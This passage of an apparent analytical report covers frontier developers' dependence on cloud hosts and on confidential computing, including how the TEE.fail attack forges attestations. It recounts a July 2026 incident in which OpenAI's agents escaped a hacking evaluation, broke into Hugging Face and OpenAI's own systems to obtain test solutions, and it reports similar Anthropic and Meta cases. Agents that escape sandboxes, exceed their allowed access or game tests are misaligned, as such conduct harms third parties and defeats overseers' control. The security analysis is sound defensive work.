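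The potential gain is growing, however. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considered it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Karnofsky's doubts about executives depend on a condition that may not hold for much longer.

### How the policy has changed

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer on this point. He also thought the existing policy was probably too detailed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It explained that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

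Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, pointed out in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of these recommendations had previously been Anthropic's own commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the current policy on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic may change the specific measures, provided the new ones are at least as robust and it publishes updates. Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate research in fields such as AI.

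The main sections of the new policy have no separate rule for cloud providers and leave unclear whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders. A designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers restrain even the insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive. This recommendation mentions employees and contractors, but not cloud providers' staff.

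Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. This recommendation could matter more to hosts, because Anthropic's largest hosts also develop AI and such a regime might remove them from the list of attackers it has to stop. Habryka had proposed a similar, explicit exception for major cloud providers, but Anthropic's version would apply only if the regime came into force.

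Anthropic is also becoming less dependent on hosts. In October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security to its roadmap, with a target date of July 2027. It said these areas mattered more as it built its own data centres and made more use of "bare-metal" servers, which have no virtual machine layer. Owning a building removes the conflict of interest with a host, but Anthropic would still have to trust the technicians, who would be its own employees. The 2025 standard excluded employees with access to the machines from its scope.

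Anthropic's longer-term research gave lower priority to protection from a host. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) listed a study of confidential computing for all its model development among the candidate projects in February. In April the company reported work on two other projects. One is a prototype of a highly secure research environment, which mainly tested how much such security would slow the company's work, with less focus on physical controls. The other checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that somebody had altered or replaced the model but not that somebody had copied it.

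### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI also depends on hosts, including Microsoft and Oracle, but its security commitment is harder to test than Anthropic's. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a "High" standard of security for models above certain capability thresholds, and describes this standard mostly through practices such as access management, supply-chain security and regular outside audits. A company can keep a promise to follow such practices and still lose its weights to a host's employee. Critics could check Anthropic's commitment more easily because it listed specific attackers.

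Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. It presents these as recommendations for the whole field, much as Anthropic now does with SL4.

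Google has an advantage in meeting the recommended security levels because it owns most of its host infrastructure. The technicians who can open those servers work for Google, so it can vet and monitor them directly. But RAND's scale includes insider threats only from SL3, so the SL2 recommendation does not require Google to stop its own technicians.

### What contracts and audits can verify

A developer that rents machines from a host has to control the host's staff through a contract. The contract can specify which data centres may hold the weights, who may enter them and how quickly the host must report a breach. It can give the developer a right to inspect. These terms give the host a financial reason to behave well and the developer a legal claim if it doesn't, but the developer can't tell from them what is happening inside the building.

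Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships, and Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties among its reasons for redacting its published risk reports. So the public can't tell whether Anthropic has negotiated better terms than an ordinary cloud customer gets.

Audits provide some evidence that a host is following its own rules. In a common type, SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, usually by checking samples of records. Sampling is good at finding routine failures. If one in 20 access records is improper, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is improper, the chance falls to about 6%. No sample will reveal a thief who leaves no record or who has an executive's help in changing the records.

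Audits are also limited in scope. A cloud provider's audit covers its general controls, and the auditor may never examine the machines that hold one tenant's weights. Anthropic hires specialists to attack its own systems, but a tenant is not normally allowed to attack the provider's hypervisor or break into its building. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but this review covers procedures rather than outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that the responsible officer had examined a hosting contract without learning whether a technician could copy the weights.

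A developer that is a large customer could ask the host for more, such as its own guards and cameras, seals on the equipment or unannounced inspections. Each would give the developer some evidence that doesn't come from the host, but the host would have to agree to it and would still run the rest of the building. Some chips can also sign a statement about the code they are running, which the developer can check without relying on what the host's staff say.

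## Protecting a model from its own host: confidential computing and TEE.fail

Confidential computing isolates data in use from the host's own software, in an area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It includes attestation, which is a chip's signed statement about itself. As Schneier explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE lets the cloud provider run the chip, the chip's maker secure it, and the customer control the data. A frontier developer could then run its model on a rented machine whose owner can't read the weights.

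### From a key in the chip to an encrypted answer

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing in its Hopper accelerators, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. An accelerator can't provide the protection alone. The server's main processor (CPU) must have its own version, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor can't reach. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the rest of the process:

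1. **A secret in the chip.** During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. Neither the host nor any software can read it.
2. **Measured start-up.** The accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and keeps a record of what it loaded.
3. **A temporary key.** The accelerator and the confidential virtual machine agree on a key for encrypting the data that passes between them.
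4. **Attestation.** The accelerator signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings. An NVIDIA service compares this report, and a similar one from the CPU, with known good values.
5. **Release of the model's key.** The developer stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. It sends the key to the confidential virtual machine only if the reports pass.
6. **Loading.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, then encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator.
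7. **Computation.** The accelerator decrypts the weights into its own memory and does the arithmetic. It blocks the host from reading that memory and switches off the ports that engineers use for debugging.
8. **Encrypted output.** The accelerator encrypts the results and returns them to the virtual machine, which sends them on over an encrypted connection.

The host still carries the data between the CPU and the accelerator, but only in encrypted form. Each message includes a tag that lets the receiver detect changes, and both ends count messages so that nobody can replay an old one.

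Large models need many accelerators, so the links between them need protection too. Hopper's eight-accelerator mode left those links unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight accelerators, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending this to a full rack in the next generation, Vera Rubin. Jain and colleagues pointed out that traffic between racks remains outside the protected area, and that a single machine without the feature breaks the protection for a model spread across several machines.

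### Whom the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing changes what a developer has to trust each party to do:

| Party | What the developer still relies on it for |
|---|---|
| The host's administrators and hypervisor | Keeping the service running, but not keeping the weights secret |
| The host's staff with physical access | Not attaching equipment to the server |
| Intel or AMD | Sound memory encryption and firmware, and safe signing keys |
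| NVIDIA | The same for the accelerator, and an honest verification service |
| The developer's own staff and software suppliers | Safe code inside the confidential virtual machine |

The last row matters because attestation identifies code without showing that the code is safe. If a developer had approved a software package that included the malicious LiteLLM release, the machine would have passed every check and then run it. Container escapes also remain a problem. NVIDIA's performance test ran the model in a container using the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and an attacker who escaped from such a container would still be inside the confidential virtual machine, with access to the weights.

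Confidential computing also does not protect availability. A host can always cut the power or disconnect the network, and NVIDIA excludes this from what it promises to prevent.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows its HGX B300, a current Blackwell server, by running an open model with 397 billion parameters with the protection on and off. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, the protected server produced 2.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second, depending on how many requests it was handling at once. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, it produced 1.0% to 3.6% fewer. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its 14 results average about 96%.

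The loss is small because the weights stay in the accelerator's memory while the model is running, so the server doesn't have to encrypt and decrypt them for each request. Most of the delay comes from the extra work of sending each task to the accelerator securely. NVIDIA's results also relied on recent changes to the serving software, so a developer using different software could lose more. Jain and colleagues cited earlier research that put the added delay at about 10–20%.

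Even 4% is expensive at the scale of a frontier developer. SpaceX's Colossus data centre reportedly leases for $1.25 billion a month. At that price, replacing 4% of the output would cost about $50 million a month if every machine were serving users.

Most AI services still run without this protection, according to Jain and colleagues. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use. The paper described a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Developers have to manage large numbers of keys, for example, and investigate incidents on machines whose memory they have deliberately made hard to inspect. Attestations from different chip makers also had no common format.

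### TEE.fail: breaking the protection for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small device between a server's memory module and the slot it plugs into, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. *TEE.fail*, a summary of the work (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), explains that the CPUs encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way every time. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern.

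Intel's earlier technology for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel adopted the simpler encryption for servers to protect up to a terabyte.

Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. That is within the budget of the amateur attackers RAND's SL1 is meant to stop. But the attack also requires expertise, physical access to the server and control of the host's operating system. A cloud provider has all three, while a single technician may have only physical access.

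The results differed between the three chip makers:

- **Intel.** The researchers extracted a key that underpins attestation for TDX and for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs. They took it from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, and could then forge attestations for machines with no protection at all.
- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine had AMD's newest processors and a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which AMD had added against earlier attacks of this kind.
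- **NVIDIA.** They did not break into the accelerator. They combined a forged Intel attestation with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and so passed NVIDIA's checks while running AI software without protection.

The forged attestations are probably the greater danger to an AI developer. An attacker could use one to make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's system might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker needs to tamper with only one genuine processor, which could be anywhere. The forgeries would work until Intel discovered that the processor's attestation key had been stolen and revoked it.

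A later post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, put the time needed at about 15 minutes. It said that the researchers had forged a report with nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating. The researchers mainly targeted blockchain services, which use TEEs on computers owned by strangers, and did not demonstrate the theft of a frontier model. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

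### Why the chip makers won't fix it

Intel and AMD both replied that they do not promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed three generations of Xeon server processors to which the researchers had extended their work, and said that Intel's position on such physical attacks had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company did not plan to provide a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update could not correct the encryption in existing CPUs, so a real solution needs new hardware. According to the Ethereum forum post, Intel had not issued a CVE number, so customers who follow public vulnerability databases might never hear of the problem.

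The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's physical security and mainly fears hackers or other tenants, but it is much less helpful to a developer who fears the data centre's owner or staff. In the dispute over Anthropic's policy on insiders, Habryka was concerned about a team with unlimited physical access to the machines. Intel and AMD do not promise that confidential computing will protect against such a team.

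In an NVIDIA document published two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among the company's goals, including attacks that use devices placed on the server's memory connections. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt that memory, and both companies exclude attacks using such devices from the protection they offer. A developer who had read only NVIDIA's document could reasonably have expected protection that the server as a whole did not provide.

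Some services responded to TEE.fail by checking where a processor is before trusting its attestation, or by accepting attestations only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. These checks help against an outsider who forges an attestation at home. They do little to protect a developer from its own host, since the host usually supplies the information about where its processors are and who can reach them.

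### What researchers found in 2026

NVIDIA's design is hard for outsiders to assess because the company publishes only an overview and keeps much of the software secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the design works on the H100. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record how they communicate with the accelerator, and compared the results with the company's patents.

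*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that some data crosses between the CPU and the accelerator without encryption. When the driver sends the accelerator a command, it encrypts the command itself but not the information that organises the queue of commands. According to the paper's slides, the system secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". This is a much smaller weakness than TEE.fail, because the exposed information isn't the weights. It could still help an attacker learn what the machine is doing or interfere with it. The team tested a single H100, not the newer Blackwell accelerators, and reported its findings to NVIDIA.

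Gu and colleagues also listed a dozen recent studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. Many of these flaws, like the Container Toolkit's and unlike TEE.fail, can be fixed by updates. The memory weakness behind TEE.fail remained unfixed, and Chuang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it affected nearly all server TEEs then on sale.

### The accelerator's reliance on the CPU

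TEE.fail reached NVIDIA's protection through the CPU because the accelerator depends on it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft standard for RAND's highest security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues identified this dependence as a gap. They pointed out that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and to verify the code it runs.

The CPU protects the confidential virtual machine, which has full authority to configure the accelerator and holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the accelerator. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine gains that authority and access without having to defeat the accelerator's own defences, such as its firmware check.

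Under the draft, the accelerator would control access to its own memory, and the host couldn't override it even with administrator rights. The accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting any data, and encrypt the results before restoring that access. It would run only signed code. A hostile host might still combine permitted operations in an order that leaked the weights, so the draft also calls for checks on whole sequences of operations. Current commercial accelerators have no mechanism for this.

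### Taking the CPU out: Ascend-CC

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, removes the need to trust the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues write that the accelerator isolates its own memory and that its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. If the weights and their keys are readable only inside the accelerator, an attacker watching the CPU's memory learns neither.

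Ascend-CC would therefore probably stop the route that TEE.fail used, but a developer would still have to trust the accelerator's maker, and Ascend-CC would also need protection against someone who tampers with the accelerator itself. Tampering with an accelerator is harder than tampering with ordinary memory modules, which plug into slots, because the accelerator's memory sits inside the same sealed package as its processor. Gu and colleagues noted that opening the package to read the memory would probably destroy the chip, but a well-funded state could afford to ruin many chips while learning how to do it.

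Developers can't add such a design to the accelerators they already rent. Thiergart and colleagues warned that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must request them while a chip is being designed. As a partial alternative, they suggested that developers combine a model's operations into larger blocks and check that these can't leak data, whether run alone or in sequence. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

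### A sealed module for the weights

A more radical proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all the calculations inside. Gekker and colleagues compared it to the hardware security modules that already protect cryptographic keys. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers for an attacker to exploit. It would accept a question and return an answer, but would have no command for reading out the weights.

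The proposed chip would store the weights in write-once memory. Fixed connections would carry them only to the computing circuits, and a separate monitor would stop the chip if it did anything unexpected. The module would erase its contents if someone tried to open it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security priorities by importance, placing the module eighth and ordinary confidential computing fourth.

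Nobody has built a security module that contains a full AI accelerator. Existing modules contain fairly simple chips, whereas an accelerator would have to be cooled, repaired and updated without giving attackers a way in. Gekker and colleagues suggested aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. Leading firms estimated that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

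Even with a perfect module, a customer can train another model to imitate the protected model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can copy some of the model's abilities without access to the weights. The module would also be of little use during training, when the weights change constantly and researchers need to examine them.

### Scattering the weights in memory: CloakLM

Both of these remedies need new hardware, but Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, a software defence, for existing accelerators. They had reconstructed a model from a copy of the accelerator's memory, largely because serving software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM breaks up this order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering the weights across that memory in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the connection to the CPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down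 anyone trying to copy the memory.

In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, CloakLM caused no measurable delay in normal service. The time needed to copy a 48-gigabyte model rose from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. With CloakLM running, the team could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the time it had previously needed to rebuild 11 gigabytes. Those 64 megabytes are split into 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

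However, an attacker might not need to try every arrangement. CloakLM moves the pieces without changing their contents, so someone who knew about the defence could look for pieces whose numbers seem to belong together. The team tested CloakLM against attacks devised for unprotected systems, and did not show how well it would resist one designed to defeat it. The team also only simulated the hardware for intercepting data between the CPU and the accelerator, and tested that attack on a small image classifier.

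CloakLM's main limit is that it depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being trustworthy. Anyone who controls these can find the pieces of the weights. A cloud provider usually controls the hypervisor and the firmware, so CloakLM offers little protection against a provider determined to steal the weights. It is more useful against other tenants and people who obtain a raw copy of the memory. It could also supplement confidential computing, which restricts access to the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted.

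### Does the dependence move to the chip maker?

A developer that rents ordinary machines already has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, because malicious firmware or a badly designed chip could expose the weights. Confidential computing makes that trust more important, because the developer now relies on the chip makers' keys and verification services to determine which machines receive the weights. But it also stops a host's administrator from copying the weights simply by reading the server's memory. A chip maker that wanted to steal them would usually need some access to the host's machines as well, so a theft would often require two companies to fail rather than one.

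How much confidential computing reduces a developer's risk depends on which attacks come through the host. In the earlier illustration, the chance of theft in a year was 10% through the developer's own layers and 5% through the host's, or 14.5% in total. If confidential computing stopped four in five of the attacks through the host, the total would fall to 10.9%. If most of those attacks were physical and it stopped only one in five, the total would be 13.6%. A new flaw in the protection could also raise the risk for every customer at once, whichever cloud they used.

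Current products make a developer less dependent on its host's software and remote staff, but the developer still depends on the host to guard the building. Only new hardware, such as a working secure weight module, could remove much of that remaining dependence, and the developer would then rely even more on the hardware's maker.

Confidential computing helps less when the host also designs the chips. Amazon, for example, makes the Nitro technology and Trainium accelerators that Gekker and colleagues listed as hardware available for confidential computing. A developer that uses them can reduce the number of Amazon employees who could take its weights, but it still has to trust Amazon.

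## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hosting contracts and confidential computing protect a developer from its host, but a developer's AI can also attack a host. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack in an isolated test environment, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in JFrog Artifactory, a third-party program that stores and distributes software packages.

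In the test, called ExploitGym, the agents had to exploit software flaws. Both companies concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

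### Why Hugging Face opens strangers' files

Developers publish models, datasets and small applications called Spaces on Hugging Face for others to download or use. It distributes models roughly as PyPI distributes Python packages, so a company can depend on it without renting any machines from it.

Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview the first rows and search the contents. A dataset may come with settings that specify how the server should read it, and sometimes with its own loading code. If the server applies the settings or runs the code without enough checks, whoever uploaded the dataset can run commands on Hugging Face's machines. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit had a similar weakness.

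Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws of this kind, and describes data processing as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". "Uniquely" is a little strong, because any service that converts uploaded documents or images has a related problem. The problem was worse here because the servers that opened strangers' datasets also held credentials for other internal systems, so an intruder on one of those servers could reach those systems too. Hugging Face has since fixed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what may run on its servers.

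### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code store and messaging system. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from their first command on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

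Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down by day. The busiest was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or an average of about one every 11 seconds.

The agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published packages were clean. This was the most important finding for the rest of the industry, because an altered model or package could have spread to its users, as the malicious LiteLLM release did.

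On 13 July the agents changed one of the private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release. Hugging Face's defences probably deserve only part of the credit for that, because the agents were looking for test answers. An intruder with the same access who wanted to poison software would have tried much harder to get a change through.

The attack also passed through companies that had nothing to do with the test. The agents used an unsecured application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's own platform was not breached. In an updated statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services, using credentials exposed on the public internet. The agents also found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Their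 success therefore depended on weaknesses at OpenAI, JFrog, a Modal customer and Hugging Face, and among careless users, and none of these parties could see or repair the others' weaknesses.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 8 July the agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw.

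| Date | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the first flaw to JFrog and restarts its hacking tests a day later | OpenAI thinks the problem is solved; Hugging Face has heard nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th | Hugging Face knows it has an intruder; OpenAI does not know its agents are involved |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It knows that AI agents did it, but not whose |
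| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither has linked the attack to OpenAI |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects agents attacking its own research systems | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies find that they hold the same stolen credentials | Both know that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | The public does not yet know which software was flawed |
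| 27 July | JFrog announces fixes, with published records of the flaws | Other Artifactory customers know what to update |

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. His timeline puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July rather than the 17th.

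Until then, each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face had what SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls "the victim's view". It could follow the intruder's steps inside its own systems but could not tell whether a criminal had tricked a commercial model into helping or was running a freely available one. It reported the incident to the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify who was behind the agents.

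OpenAI's first statement left many questions unanswered, and three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for more detail. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting its part.

### What faster exchange could have changed

Hugging Face's investigation found two clues that pointed to OpenAI: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and an account on an outside service that the agents had used for storage. It is unclear when Hugging Face found them. If it already had them on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, the two companies could have compared findings that day and confirmed the link to OpenAI three days earlier. If Hugging Face had shared the clues with AI developers on 13 July, OpenAI could have searched its own records almost a week earlier.

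Knowing the truth on 14 July would have helped OpenAI most. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, but on 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's research systems, partly by using material left over from the earlier activity. They read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. If OpenAI had known earlier, it would presumably have stopped the tests and cleaned up before this break-in.

Victims have good reasons to hesitate to share clues like these. A server's name in an attack log doesn't prove that its owner is the attacker, since the owner may be another victim. Hugging Face was also still working out what it had lost and had no particular reason to suspect one of its own customers.

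On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI had an earlier chance to warn Hugging Face. Its existing policy for reporting flaws to software makers seems to have worked, because JFrog heard within a day. But the policy doesn't cover warning other companies that a model has been breaking out of its tests and may attack them. By then, OpenAI could have told Hugging Face that in May its agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create files and a small application on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but a warning might have prompted Hugging Face to look for other leaked credentials.

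Probably no one at OpenAI could have given that warning, because the company would first have had to share information internally. A team had noticed some forbidden internet access in May, but even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing.

Even perfect information sharing would have had limits. Nobody knew about the flaw that the agents used from 8 July, so nobody could have warned OpenAI of it. Once the agents were running commands at Hugging Face, they spread through its systems in less than 13 hours, over a weekend, so a bulletin passed between security teams on Monday morning would have come too late. Even with a warning, only Hugging Face could repair its own dataset servers.

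Stopping the tests would have done more than any message. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed that monitoring knowing what had gone wrong, so it is harder to predict how well it would work in a different incident. A new rule for staff may matter as much. They are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas in June they let it continue.

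### Repairing Artifactory

Many companies besides OpenAI run Artifactory, so the flaws OpenAI's agents found also existed in other companies' systems. OpenAI did not name Artifactory in its statement of 21 July. This left other customers unaware of the flaws for six days, but it also avoided directing attackers to the program before a fix was ready.

JFrog announced the fixes on 27 July in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Willison (2026) counted eight CVE records credited to OpenAI staff in the new version's release notes. The security firm Tenable rates the group's severity at 9.8 out of 10 in *JFrog Artifactory* (2026), an entry for its scanning software.

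JFrog updated the copies it runs for cloud customers, but customers who run their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version themselves. An advantage of relying on a host is that it can repair every customer's system at once, without each customer having to hear about the flaw and act on it.

OpenAI's report describes another flaw, CVE-2026-66384, that agents had exploited since 9 July in an attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)*, JFrog fixed it only in the version after the July one. Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) shows that the same version also fixed a much milder flaw, which OpenAI found and whose record appeared on 12 August. As with NVIDIA's first patch for its toolkit, customers who updated promptly in July may have thought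 they were fully protected.

JFrog concluded that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, noting that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the outage of 4 July, the example partly undermines the conclusion, because the agents found another way out about two days after the rebuild. Fast repair helps against reported flaws, but a company facing an attacker that keeps finding new ones also needs the independent layers that RAND recommends. OpenAI accepts this in its report and now runs such tests inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls.

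### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of which were decoys. Ten analysts spending one minute on each event would have needed about three and a half working days, during which the company would not have known which credentials to replace first.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, which it used through their developers' paid online services. The models refused. Analysing an attack requires giving the model the attacker's actual commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender who submitted such material from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

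Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes the weights for anyone to download. The model helped to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials, separate real damage from decoys and decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face said that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on its own machines, Hugging Face also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

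Hugging Face advised other defenders that before an incident, they should choose and test a capable model they can run on their own infrastructure. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and shared its experience with the providers. The Stack reported that the advice caught the attention of security practitioners and technology investors.

The advice is sound for a company like Hugging Face, which has the machines and staff to run a large model. A small firm may have neither and would have to look for them during an attack. Attackers can use open-weight models too, so these models remove a disadvantage for defenders rather than give them an advantage. That disadvantage was unusually clear in this case, because the attacking models had run with reduced safeguards, which their developer had authorised, while the models Hugging Face first tried for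 its defence had full safeguards.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets vetted defenders use its models with fewer restrictions. This addresses the refusals only for companies that a provider has approved in time, and Hugging Face got access after the attack. A defender would also still have to send its logs, including any live credentials, to an outside company.

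### Anthropic and Meta find similar cases

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which its models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

These models were doing an exercise in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another computer on a fictional network. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the exercise connected to the internet. The models therefore did not need to escape from anything to get online.

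Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity, according to PBS. This episode is stronger evidence for sharing information about incidents than anything in the Hugging Face case, because one developer's public statement led a competitor to discover old incidents within nine days and inform victims who might otherwise never have found out.

Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test after a configuration error by Irregular gave the model internet access. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, noted that the admission came a day after Meta launched its first coding agent. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's safeguards, including how it decides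 to relax a model's restrictions for testing. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports Irregular's position that no model had escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated.

Anthropic and Meta are competitors, but similar mistakes at the same supplier, Irregular, exposed both. A developer that checked only its own systems would have missed the danger. A shared supplier can also spread a remedy quickly, and Irregular said it was preparing guidance on running such tests safely.

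Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it added other layers, such as monitoring that can intervene during a test.

### California's lawsuit

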